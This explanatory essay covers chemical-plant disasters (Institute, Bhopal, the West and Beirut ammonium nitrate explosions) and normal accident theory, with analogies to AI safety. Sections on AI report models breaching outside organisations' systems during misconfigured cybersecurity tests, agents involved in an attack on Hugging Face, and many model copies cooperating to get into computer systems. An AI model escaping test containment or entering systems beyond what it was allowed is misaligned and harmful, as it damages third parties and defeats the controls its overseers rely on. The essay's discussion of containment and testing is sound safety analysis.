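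The shift supervisor used a computer program to predict where the cloud would go. UCC had never set up the program for aldicarb oxime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Halting Output of Pesticide in Gas Leak*, so he entered MIC instead. The program predicted that the cloud would stay on the site, but the cloud drifted over a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. About 135 people went to hospital for treatment, 28 were admitted, and nobody died.

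The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Leak Tied to Storing Gas in Steam Vessel* (1985) reported a delay of at least 19 minutes in warning residents. That figure may come from an error in the plant's telephone log, which listed a 9:35 call to the county at 9:44. According to Coppock, UCC called the county about 11 minutes after the release. The public siren took around half an hour to sound, however, and a local survey found that the sirens had failed to warn most residents.

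UCC blamed the leak on equipment failure and human error. The federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, began a full inspection of the site in September 1985. It later alleged 221 violations and proposed a penalty of $1,377,700, and the US labor secretary spoke of "complacency" at the plant. UCC's president, Robert Kennedy, disputed most of the allegations and said the company would appeal. For the leak itself, OSHA settled for $4,400 over five serious violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

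The leak was far less dangerous than the one at Bhopal, and it did not test the barriers around Institute's MIC. But it undermined Browning's praise for the plant's "extremely well-run organization." The staff had stored a reactive chemical in a vessel meant for another job and failed to notice for days that it was heating up. UCC had spent its $5 million on the MIC unit, but this accident happened in an old unit that the company was about to replace.

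### The explosion of August 2008

On the night of 28 August 2008, Bayer's staff were restarting the unit that made methomyl, another pesticide ingredient, after installing a new control system. The unit had a vessel called the residue treater, which broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent. Operators were supposed to fill it with clean solvent and heat it before adding any methomyl, and safety interlocks enforced that order.

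The operators bypassed the interlocks and added the methomyl first. Equipment problems earlier in the process had left far too much methomyl in the mixture. The National Research Council reports that some samples were as much as eight times over the limit, but the staff had not had time to read the laboratory results. As the pressure rose, control room staff sent two workers to investigate. The vessel exploded as they approached. One worker died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

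A tank containing 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet (21 metres) south-west of the residue treater. Debris hit the steel-mesh shield around the tank but did not damage the tank. The 5,700-pound residue treater flew north-east, away from the tank. The Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) found that the shield gave good protection against small fragments and heat. But the designers of its frame had allowed only for wind and the shield's own weight, not for the impact of a large object. The Board concluded that if the residue treater had gone the other way and struck the shield near the top of the tank, it might have torn the vent pipe and released MIC.

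Several of the Board's findings resemble what investigators found at Bhopal:

- The MIC detectors near the unit were not working. They had started giving false alarms in May, and nobody had repaired them, even though the MIC tank was full enough to supply production.
- Managers did not know that operators seldom used the written procedures and sometimes bypassed interlocks.
- The unit's technical adviser had been working up to 17 hours a day and had gone home before the explosion.
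- After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, investigators had recommended tighter control over bypassing interlocks.
- Bayer had certified to OSHA that it had corrected faults from a 2005 inspection, but some of the corrections were inadequate.

The emergency response was poor too. The county's emergency director spent much of the first hour trying to reach Bayer's incident commander, then told about 40,000 people to stay indoors. Bayer later tried to use a transport-security law to keep documents from the public. Its president admitted to Congress that one motive was to prevent a debate about MIC.

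UCC had sold the plant 22 years earlier, so this accident is weak evidence about the company. It is more useful for judging whether an American location and the safety laws passed after Bhopal were enough to keep MIC safe. Operators still bypassed interlocks a short distance from an MIC tank. The shield did protect the tank, which held 6.8 tons, much less than Bhopal's 41 tonnes.

There is also expert evidence that Bayer's improvements eventually made Institute much safer. In 2011, shortly before Bayer gave up MIC there, a court appointed the chemical engineer M. Sam Mannan to assess the redesigned MIC unit. He considered two ways MIC might escape, a condenser leak and sabotage, and judged the risk "very low", according to the National Research Council. His conclusion is not evidence that the plant was safe in 1984 or 2008.

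### Could it have happened in a rich country?

Gupta warns against assuming that such accidents cannot happen in developed countries. He cites an Environmental Protection Agency report that counted 17 toxic releases in the United States, in the 25 years before 1989, that exceeded Bhopal's in volume and toxicity. He says they did not cause mass casualties because few people lived nearby. Gupta reports this count second-hand, and volume and toxicity alone do not show that a release could have spread through a city as Bhopal's did. But if the count is roughly right, large releases were not limited to poor countries.

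Gideon took the opposite view in January 1985. He thought Bhopal was an anomaly for a major American company and that a similar accident in the United States would more likely happen at a firm that used chemicals than at one that made them. He had recently visited UCC's MIC-handling site in Georgia, where workers wore suits with bottled air and kept enough caustic on hand to neutralise all the MIC, and he left convinced that a major accident there was unlikely. Seven months later UCC, a major American manufacturer, had a leak at Institute, a different plant from the one Gideon had visited.

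Gupta is right that a release like Bhopal's could have happened at Institute. The plant had a large stock of MIC, a survey had described how a runaway reaction could occur in a tank, and in 1985 staff missed the signs that a vessel was slowly heating. A death toll like Bhopal's was less likely. Institute had local emergency planning and hospitals that the company could brief quickly, and officials there told people to stay indoors, whereas police in Bhopal told people to run. But a university adjoined the plant, so Institute lacked the empty land that Gupta credits with saving lives elsewhere.

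### One AI model under different safeguards

The Institute and Bhopal plants stored the same chemical with different safety measures, and an AI developer can likewise run one model under different safety measures. In a public product, the developer usually filters requests and watches for misuse. In a training run, the developer may give the model more tools and fewer restrictions. An outside contractor may turn off the model's safeguards to test what it can do, and rely on an isolated test system to contain it. A good safety record in the public product is therefore weak evidence that the model will be safe in a training run or a test.

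Three developers disclosed failures of this kind in 2026. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Meta disclosed in August, and Google in September, that their models had also entered outside companies' systems during misconfigured tests.

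A misconfigured test is the fault of the people who set it up and of the developer that let its model run in it. When a contractor runs the test, the arrangement resembles that of UCC and UCIL, because one company supplies the hazard and another maintains the barriers. The developer usually knows more than the contractor about what its model can do, as UCC knew more than UCIL about runaway reactions in MIC tanks after its 1984 survey. The developer should therefore check the contractor's containment before handing over a model with its safeguards off.

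These breaches did far less harm than a toxic release. Test systems are harder to inspect than chemical plants, because one may exist for only a day, while the plants at Institute and Bhopal stayed in one place for years. An inspector with a list of sites would miss many test systems, so the developer needs to set containment rules that apply wherever its model runs.

AI developers can also warn each other about faults in their tests. UCC did not share its survey with the Bhopal plant because one cooling system there was different. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it didn't tell other companies about a faulty test because their test systems were not identical to its own.

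## Ammonium nitrate: a common product that is catastrophic in bulk

Farmers who sprayed Sevin never handled MIC, but those who use ammonium nitrate spread the dangerous substance itself on their fields. It is a white salt that supplies crops with nitrogen and is sold as small pellets called prills. Mining companies also mix it with fuel oil to blast rock. A few clean bags in a barn are very unlikely to explode, but explosions of large stores and cargoes have killed hundreds of people at a time.

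### How a fertiliser detonates

Pure ammonium nitrate is stable at room temperature, and sparks, friction or a mild knock will not normally set it off, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). It melts at 155 to 169 °C and soon begins to decompose quickly. Up to about 250 °C the main reaction gives off heat:

NH₄NO₃ → N₂O + 2 H₂O

Manufacturers run this reaction under control to make nitrous oxide for hospitals. Above 250 °C a second reaction, which absorbs heat, also becomes significant:

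NH₄NO₃ ⇌ NH₃ + HNO₃

If the gases can escape, they carry heat away and the fertiliser may only melt and fume. If they are trapped, the rising pressure pushes the second reaction backwards, so it no longer cools the fertiliser.

In a detonation, a shock wave moves through the material faster than sound, and the overall reaction is

NH₄NO₃ → N₂ + ½ O₂ + 2 H₂O

A tonne of ammonium nitrate takes up about a cubic metre. When it explodes, it becomes gas that would fill roughly 1,000 cubic metres at room temperature and pressure, and far more at the temperature of the explosion.

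The reaction also leaves about 200 kilograms of unused oxygen per tonne. Any fuel mixed into the pile, such as oil, soot or melted roofing, can burn in that oxygen and add to the explosion, which is why mines use ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil for blasting. Contamination also makes the material easier to set off. Heat does too, because the molten salt fills with small gas bubbles that concentrate the energy of a shock.

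The size of the pile matters because a detonation dies out unless the reaction keeps renewing the shock wave. Hot gas expands sideways at the edges of a pile and loses pressure, which in a narrow pile weakens the wave faster than the reaction can strengthen it. The smallest width that can sustain a detonation is called the critical diameter, and for loose prills at ordinary temperatures it is around one metre. A bag is much narrower than that, but a merchant's storage bin is usually wider. Narrow piles lose this protection when heated, because the critical diameter becomes quite small just below the melting point.

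A fire does not always cause a detonation. Fires destroyed fertiliser stores in Bryan, Texas, in 2009 and Athens, Texas, in 2014, but neither store detonated. At Pryor Creek, Oklahoma, in 1973, only a few of the 14,000 tons exploded. After many burning tests, the US Bureau of Mines concluded in 1966 that a fire in normal storage was unlikely to cause a detonation. But it also warned that a large pile might detonate even if a small sample did not.

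### Four explosions

| | Texas City, 1947 | West, 2013 | Tianjin, 2015 | Beirut, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate (tonnes) | About 2,100 on the first ship to explode | 36–54 in a building, 91 in a railcar | About 800, among some 11,000 of dangerous goods | 2,750 declared |
| How long it was there | Days, during loading | Regular stock, with deliveries that month | Short-term storage at a port | Nearly six years |
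| Start of the fire | Unknown, possibly a cigarette | Disputed | Nitrocellulose that dried out and ignited | No court finding yet |
| Distance to people | A crowd on the dock | Flats about 140 m away | Homes about 600 m away | Residential districts within 1 km |
| Deaths | At least 581 | 15 | 173, including 8 missing | 218 to at least 236 |
| What the authorities knew | Government scientists had described the hazard in 1945 | Homeland Security did not know about the stock | Officials let the company operate without proper permits | Senior officials had received repeated warnings |

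At Texas City, the crew of the *Grandcamp* closed the hatches and piped steam into the burning hold, to avoid spoiling the cargo with water. Steam can smother a fire that needs air, but ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen, so the crew was heating and confining it. Many of the people killed in the explosion had come to the dock to fight the fire or watch it.

### West, Texas

The West Fertilizer Company sold seed, pesticides and fertiliser to farmers from a yard in West, a town of about 2,800 people. It kept ammonium nitrate in plywood bins next to a seed storage room, inside a wooden building with no sprinklers. After the company opened in 1962, the town built a nursing home, a block of flats and two schools within 400 metres of the yard.

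At 7:51 p.m. on 17 April 2013, about 20 minutes after the first report of a fire, roughly 27 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged over 150 buildings off the site. Pupils had gone home before the explosion, but the town later had to demolish both schools.

The Chemical Safety Board used photographs and video to reconstruct the fire. The smoke was white at first, then turned black as the fire ran short of air. Soot and melted roofing probably settled on the pile and contaminated it. Five or six minutes before the explosion, more air got in and the fire became much hotter. In the scenario the Board described most fully, gases from the hot fertiliser mixed with smoke and exploded inside the bin. This explosion set off the molten layer on top of the pile, and then the rest. The Board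 gave two other scenarios but found more problems with both, and it said the exact sequence may never be known.

Two federal rules require American companies to plan for chemical disasters: OSHA's Process Safety Management standard and the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program. Neither listed ammonium nitrate. OSHA had chosen reactive chemicals with a hazard rating of 3 or 4, but left out ammonium nitrate, which was rated 3. In the late 1990s the agency considered adding it but gave up, citing "resource constraints and other priorities." EPA's lists covered toxic and flammable substances. They had also included high explosives until 1998, when EPA removed them to settle a lawsuit by explosives manufacturers.

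The company also stored ammonia, which was on both lists. OSHA exempted the company as a retailer because more than half its income came from sales to farmers, but EPA required a risk plan for the ammonia. The company's 2011 plan listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion.

A 1971 OSHA standard did apply to the ammonium nitrate. It prohibited storing seed beside the bin the way the company did. But it allowed wooden bins, and it required sprinklers only for bagged stocks above 2,500 tons. Its title, "Explosives and Blasting Agents", gave a fertiliser dealer little reason to read it. The company should also have reported its stock to the Department of Homeland Security under an anti-terrorism rule, but it never did, and the department learned of the stock only when it exploded.

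The Board wanted both agencies to add ammonium nitrate to their lists, or consider adding it. Listing it would probably have made a careful company examine its storage more closely. It is less clear that it would have changed how the West Fertilizer Company behaved, since the company was already breaking two rules. The Board also found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with the 1971 standard, so better enforcement of that standard might have helped as much as listing the chemical.

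### The dispute over the fire

In May 2013 officials ruled the cause of the fire "undetermined" and said they could not exclude arson (The Texas Tribune, 2013). When the Chemical Safety Board published its findings in January 2016, faulty wiring, a short circuit in an electric golf cart and arson were all still possible explanations. Four months later the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled that someone had set the fire deliberately, though it had no suspects. *West Fire 'A Criminal Act'* (Neeley, 2016) reports that the ATF based its ruling on more than 400 interviews, an examination of the site and laboratory fire tests.

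ATF had far more evidence about the fire than anyone else, but an arson ruling without a suspect or a known motive is hard to check. Like UCC's claim of sabotage at Bhopal, the ruling, if correct, would explain how the accident began but not why there was so little to prevent a disaster. An electrical fault could have started the same fire in that wooden building.

### Beirut

The cargo ship *Rhosus* arrived in Beirut in November 2013, and port workers moved its ammonium nitrate into hangar 12 on 23 and 24 October 2014, according to Libnanews' *Beiruter Hafen* (2026). The ammonium nitrate stayed there until a fire set it off on 4 August 2020. Between 2014 and 2017, customs officials wrote to the courts at least six times about getting rid of it. In July 2020, the State Security agency sent a warning to the president and the prime minister.

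Lebanon has not published official findings on the explosion, so the fullest public account comes from a campaign group, Human Rights Watch. Its *Lebanon* (2021) summarises a 127-page investigation that implicated senior officials. According to DW's *HRW*, the group concluded that several authorities were "at a minimum, criminally negligent under Lebanese law". It also found strong evidence that some officials foresaw that the ammonium nitrate could kill people.

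Libnanews distinguishes between knowing about the cargo, understanding its danger and having the power to remove it. An official who had seen a letter about the hangar may have had neither the understanding nor the power. That could excuse some individuals, but not a government in which so many offices knew about the cargo for so long.

At West, the department responsible for tracking dangerous stocks did not know about the fertiliser, and the local firefighters were probably unaware that it could detonate. A working reporting system might have helped. In Beirut, the warnings reached the top of the government, but nobody moved the cargo. Requiring AI developers to report dangerous models would address a failure like the one at West, but would do little about one like Beirut's unless an official had the duty and the power to act.

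### Prosecutions and storage rules by 2026

Chinese courts sentenced 49 people over the Tianjin explosion within 15 months. In Lebanon, political opposition blocked Tarek Bitar, the judge investigating the Beirut explosion, for two years, until February 2025. By the sixth anniversary, the case had 70 defendants, including former prime minister Hassan Diab, according to Libnanews' *6 Jahre nach der Explosion im Hafen von Beirut* (2026). Bulgaria had refused to extradite the ship's owner.

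In September 2026 a prosecutor gave Bitar a confidential 270-page opinion on the case. Yeni Şafak's *Beirut port blast case nears indictment after six years* reports that the opinion holds former president Michel Aoun criminally responsible. Aoun has filed a complaint alleging fabrication, and the opinion does not bind Bitar. In November Bitar charged four retired army officers, including a former chief of staff, on suspicion that they had known about the ammonium nitrate. Later that month Lebanon's most senior judge promised an indictment before the end of the year. Naharnet's *Abboud stresses port blast indictment before year's end* (2026) noted that nobody had yet been punished.

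Federal storage rules in the United States have changed little. In 2015 OSHA narrowed the retail exemption that the West company had used for its ammonia, but a court struck down the change in 2016. The Chemical Safety Board's web page *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016), as archived in January 2017, listed all 19 of the board's recommendations as open. In 2023 Congress allowed the lapse of the anti-terrorism programme that was supposed to track the West company's stock. EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list when it revised its rule in 2024.

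Texas did more, passing a 2015 law that requires dealers to keep combustible material at least 30 feet (9 metres) from ammonium nitrate and lets fire marshals inspect their sites. The law did not move existing stores away from homes. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that 83% of the 40 Texas sites storing the fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile (400 metres) of a residence.

### The cube-root law

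Engineers estimate how far blast damage extends with a simple scaling law. An explosion releases energy *E* into air at pressure *p*. Energy divided by pressure is a volume, so its cube root is a length:

*ℓ* = (*E*/*p*)^(1/3)

In an idealised explosion, the peak pressure at distance *R* depends only on the ratio *R*/*ℓ*. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of its energy. For the same explosive, energy is proportional to mass, *W*, so

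*R*₂/*R*₁ = (*W*₂/*W*₁)^(1/3)

If one store holds 100 times as much ammonium nitrate as another, its damage radius is about 4.6 times as large (100^(1/3)). The damaged area grows with the square of the radius, so it is about 22 times as large.

Beirut's declared cargo of 2,750 tonnes was about 100 times the amount that exploded at West. The high school at West, which was damaged beyond repair, stood about 385 metres from the site. By the cube-root law, Beirut's full cargo would have produced the same peak pressure as at the school about 1.8 kilometres away. But some of the cargo may have been missing or failed to explode. In 2021 Reuters reported an FBI estimate that about 552 tonnes had exploded, which would reduce the distance to about 1.05 kilometres.

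Because the radius depends on the cube root of an explosion's size, it is fairly insensitive to errors in estimating that size. Estimates for West range from 10,000 to 40,000 pounds of TNT, but the largest implies a radius only 1.6 times that of the smallest. However, buildings may suffer more damage from a bigger explosion even at the same peak pressure, because the pressure lasts longer. The law also doesn't account for hills, other buildings, or how many people are nearby.

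### Dividing a store

If a company splits one large store into 100 equal ones, far enough apart that one explosion cannot set off another, the worst single explosion damages about 5% as much land as before. But the 100 areas at risk, if they do not overlap, together cover 4.6 times as much land as the original one. In general, dividing a store into *n* parts reduces the area of the worst explosion by a factor of *n*^(2/3) and increases the total area at risk by a factor of *n*^(1/3).

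This reduces the expected damaged area per year only if each of the 100 small stores is less than about 22% as likely to explode as the large one was. If each is just as likely to explode, the expected area rises 4.6-fold. Getting below 22% may be hard if the large store had trained staff and sprinklers while the small ones are wooden sheds like the one at West.

A society might still prefer the small stores, because a city can recover more easily from several small explosions spread over many years than from one that wrecks its port and hospitals. The people living near the new sites could reasonably disagree, since they had faced no such danger before.

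The sites also have to be far enough apart. In the Bureau of Mines tests, an exploding charge one metre wide could set off pure ammonium nitrate up to 19 feet (5.8 metres) away, and a mixture with fuel oil up to 50 feet (15 metres) away. A larger charge would need a wider gap. At West, the blast overturned the railcar holding 91 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, but the load did not detonate. If it had, the explosion would have involved more than four times as much and damaged about 2.7 times the area.

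### Many copies of one AI model

Ammonium nitrate is a closer comparison than MIC for AI models that developers release, because customers use the hazardous product itself. One copy of a model that writes code or answers letters may be able to do little harm, but many copies could divide up a difficult task and share what they learned, as about 1,200 AI agents did around the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

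The Bureau of Mines' warning about small samples is relevant to testing AI models. If some harmful behaviour appears only when many copies interact, a developer could test one copy thoroughly and never see it. Passing that test would be good evidence that the model is safe for a customer who runs one copy, but weak evidence that it is safe for a company that runs thousands with a shared message board. Developers should therefore test copies together, in the largest numbers and with the same communication channels that they expect to allow.

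The analogy fails when it comes to quantities. No measured law links the number of copies to the harm they can do. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a computer system. If 1,000 copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

But copies of one model tend to make similar attempts. If all 1,000 try the same thing, the chance stays close to 0.1%. If they cooperate well, it could exceed 63%. The chance depends on the task, the model and how the copies communicate, so a limit on the number of copies would be largely a guess, and there may be no equivalent of a critical diameter.

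Distance protects one pile of fertiliser from another, but it would not separate copies of an AI model, because AI agents can communicate across the world in less than a second. To separate them, a developer would have to block shared messages, files and passwords. Even then, copies in separate companies could all respond badly to the same input, whereas a fire at one fertiliser store does not start fires at the others.

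## Chemical plants as complex, tightly coupled systems

The fertiliser shed at West had almost no safeguards, which easily explains how a fire there became a disaster. The Bhopal plant had at least seven safety barriers, but the gas got past all of them in one night. One explanation is that certain kinds of plant are bound to have such accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had proposed this in his book *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984, before the Bhopal accident that year.

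Perrow developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

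### Two dimensions

Perrow classifies systems first by how their parts interact. In a linear system, steps follow an expected order and a failure is easy to trace. In a complex system, parts sit close together, share supplies or affect each other through feedback loops, so a failure in one can spread to another in ways nobody planned. Operators often have to infer what is happening from indirect readings.

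His second dimension, coupling, is how little slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be paused, the steps must come in a fixed order, and the only backups are those the designers provided. A loosely coupled system gives people time to improvise.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
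| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam is linear because its failures are easy to understand, but tightly coupled because one failed part soon brings down others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

Perrow calls chemical plants complex because they use waste heat from one part of the process to warm another. This saves fuel, but a fault in the first part then changes the temperature in the second. The plants are tightly coupled because a reaction continues whether or not the staff are ready for it.

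The Bhopal plant was both complex and tightly coupled. The jumper line between two vent systems gave water a possible route to the tank. UCIL tightened the coupling when it stopped refrigerating the MIC, because operators then had less time to respond to a reaction. Perrow's chart gives the whole chemical industry a single point, so it doesn't show such differences. He does accept that a system's position on it can change. He writes that air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft further apart.

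Perrow's theory concerns systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. According to *Book Review*, an essay on his work, it therefore leaves out diffuse harms that happen by design, such as pollution from burning fossil fuels. In the chemical industry, the theory covers a tank releasing its contents over a city but not farm workers breathing in pesticide year after year.

### The argument for inevitable accidents

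Perrow's argument has six premises:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings.
2. Designers add safeguards, but these can fail too.
3. In a complex system, small failures sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone can stop them.
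5. Extra safeguards make the system more complex, which creates new ways for failures to combine.
6. Reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions from the top, while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the fault, and it is hard for one organisation to do both.

Charles Perrow concludes that no design can prevent every accident in a complex, tightly coupled system. He argues that if the worst accident would be catastrophic, society should abandon the system, shrink it or redesign it.

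There is good evidence for the fifth premise. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. The publisher's page for Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown.

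The claim that accidents are inevitable is the weakest part of the argument. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* fairly objects that complexity and tight coupling do not produce accidents by themselves. Something has to fail first, and the theory doesn't predict how often that will happen. If each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, one plant running for 40 years has a 0.4% chance of an accident, which its owner might reasonably ignore. Among 500 such plants, the chance of at least one accident in 40 years is 86%. An accident can therefore be very likely for a society even when it is very unlikely at any particular plant.

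### Was Bhopal a normal accident?

Bhopal made Perrow's theory of normal accidents famous. A reviewer wrote in *Normal Accidents* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) that Bhopal, Chernobyl and two other disasters had borne out his warnings perfectly. Perrow disagreed. He wrote that "none of these were truly system accidents", his other term for normal accidents, and that all four were "clearly avoidable". In the purest kind of system accident, he explained, "no one did anything seriously wrong".

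Bhopal was still arguably a normal accident, because chemists only partly understood MIC. Ayres and Rohatgi report that before Bhopal nobody knew of commercial-grade MIC polymerising spontaneously. Traces of other chemicals seemed to keep it stable, but UCC's research never established which ones or how. Ayres and Rohatgi question whether anyone can know enough about such a process in advance to make it totally safe.

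If Bloch is right about the rusty vent pipes, the plant also had an interaction that took years to appear. The link between a leaking pump seal and a rusty valve above a tank is the kind of interaction Perrow meant.

But the staff did not need to understand any of this to prevent the disaster. Under UCC's operating manual, they were supposed to keep MIC near 0 °C and always below 15 °C, but the tanks were usually at about 20 °C. Everyone who had read the manual knew that MIC was dangerous. Auditors had reported in 1982 that workers were leaving out slip blinds. UCIL had only one safety official for all its plants, of which there were 14 according to *Complexity and catastrophe*.

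Perrow's verdict is more convincing. The rust might have surprised even careful operators, but they would have had a cold tank and a working temperature alarm when the water got in.

### Wind, people and timing

Bhopal led Perrow to extend his theory. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of such a disaster for decades, but it had happened at only one. He inferred that catastrophes are hard to produce. The release must be large, and the wind must carry it towards people or a spark must ignite it. The people must be close by, in homes that let the gas in, with no warning and little help from the plant.

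In 1974 an explosion devastated a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, and part of the nearby town. It happened on a Saturday, when few workers were at the plant and most of the townspeople were out shopping. There was no such luck at Bhopal, which Perrow, in a passage that Gupta quotes, called a rare accident that "could hardly have been worse". He added that such accidents "are hard to arrange".

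Perrow too cites the American count of 17 releases with Bhopal's potential, none of which became a catastrophe. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if each release had a 16% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 17 did. An industry can have a dangerous number of large releases and still go decades without one that kills many people.

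### Four barriers and one cause

Perrow lists among the features of complex systems the "common-mode connection", where separate parts depend on the same supply, room or team. Such a connection can let one cause disable several safety barriers at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose a tank has four barriers, each unavailable 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are out at a given moment is

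0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that managers withdraw all four together 5% of the time, perhaps because they think of the plant as closed. For the other 95%, the barriers fail independently as before. The chance becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501, or about 1 in 20.

That is 500 times the first figure. An inspector who checks each barrier's records separately could miss the difference. If the shared withdrawals make up half of each barrier's downtime, each barrier is unavailable 10% of the time, just as in the independent case.

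Engineers often write β for the share of a barrier's downtime that comes from the common cause. With *n* barriers, each unavailable a fraction *q* of the time, the chance that all are out is roughly

β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]^*n*

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Four barriers all out | Five barriers all out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 990 |
| 10% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
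| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

A fifth barrier makes the system ten times safer if the barriers are independent, but it barely helps if even 1% of their downtime has a common cause. In that case, the money would be better spent on keeping the barriers independent.

Several safeguards at Bhopal were lost because methyl isocyanate (MIC) production had ended and maintenance had been cut, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly understated the danger. People could have foreseen it from a list of everything that was switched off, without a theory of complex systems.

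### The high-reliability reply

High-reliability theory starts from organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Its proponents studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power-grid operators and firefighting teams. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list four features that these researchers credit for the good records:

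- Leaders put safety alongside performance, and everyone agrees on both goals.
- People on the spot can make decisions, guided by a strong shared culture.
- The organisation learns from accidents and near misses.
- It has plenty of backups.

The second feature is a reply to Perrow's sixth premise. If an organisation gives everyone the same training and values, they can decide locally and still act together.

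Dulac and colleagues are unconvinced because they think these organisations are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. The safety of these systems therefore supports Perrow's theory more than it contradicts it.

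Safety is also almost the whole purpose of air traffic control, while a chemical company exists to sell chemicals and has to balance safety against other goals. NASA had to do the same with the Space Shuttle. More than 4,000 of the Shuttle's components were in its most critical categories, and at any time it had over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who had an obvious interest in the result, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan added that people in such organisations can take in only part of what is happening, and that groups within them protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective and people often failed to learn from accidents. He later argued that backups can do more harm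 than good.

Sagan's work is valuable because it applies both theories to the same events, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Perrow's supporters can point to the many close calls, and their opponents can reply that none ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

### Can anyone test the theory?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. He also thinks that later versions such as Sagan's, which add power and group interests, replace the theory instead of extending it.

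Perrow's theory is hard to test if its concepts are vague. If nobody can measure complexity and coupling in advance, an analyst can call a plant complex after it has an accident and linear if it never does. Perrow's judgement on Bhopal makes testing harder still, because it lets him set aside any accident that someone could have avoided. In his defence, he cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and supported his theory, so testing is possible at least within one industry.

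### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but thinks he is too pessimistic. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which she co-wrote, argues that he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify the design or decouple its parts. DuPont, for example, made MIC without storing it. The criticism is a little unfair, since Perrow's encyclopedia entry also recommends redesigning systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He and Leveson differ mainly over how often organisations will accept the loss of efficiency that such changes bring.

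Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also discuss both theories. Leveson herself treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident happens when people and machines fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as "no water may enter the MIC tank". This can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts can still interact dangerously.

Leveson's method for finding such problems is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each process, ask how each control action could become unsafe, and work out what might cause it to. At Bhopal, an analyst would have asked what happens if a supervisor responds late to a leak, and found that the temperature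 alarm could no longer prompt him to hurry.

STPA does not address whether accidents are inevitable. A plant's managers can use it to find missing controls, but it does not ensure that they will pay for the repairs.

### Complexity in AI systems

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply both theories to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They argue that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more normal accidents. Tools that explain an AI system's decisions can add to the problem, just as two conflicting pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion at Three Mile Island. An AI system that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation.

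Williams and Yampolskiy also adopt an earlier proposal for reconciling the two theories. On this view, a well-run organisation stays safe for a time, as high-reliability theory describes, but its staff slowly depart from the written procedures. When an emergency then requires close coordination, they are no longer prepared for it, and the organisation has the kind of accident that normal accident theory describes.

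Their paper predates systems in which thousands of AI agents run at once. A chatbot is loosely coupled if its user reads each answer before acting on it. Agents that act on each other's output without waiting for a person are much more tightly coupled. If they also share software and storage, they can affect each other in ways their developer never planned.

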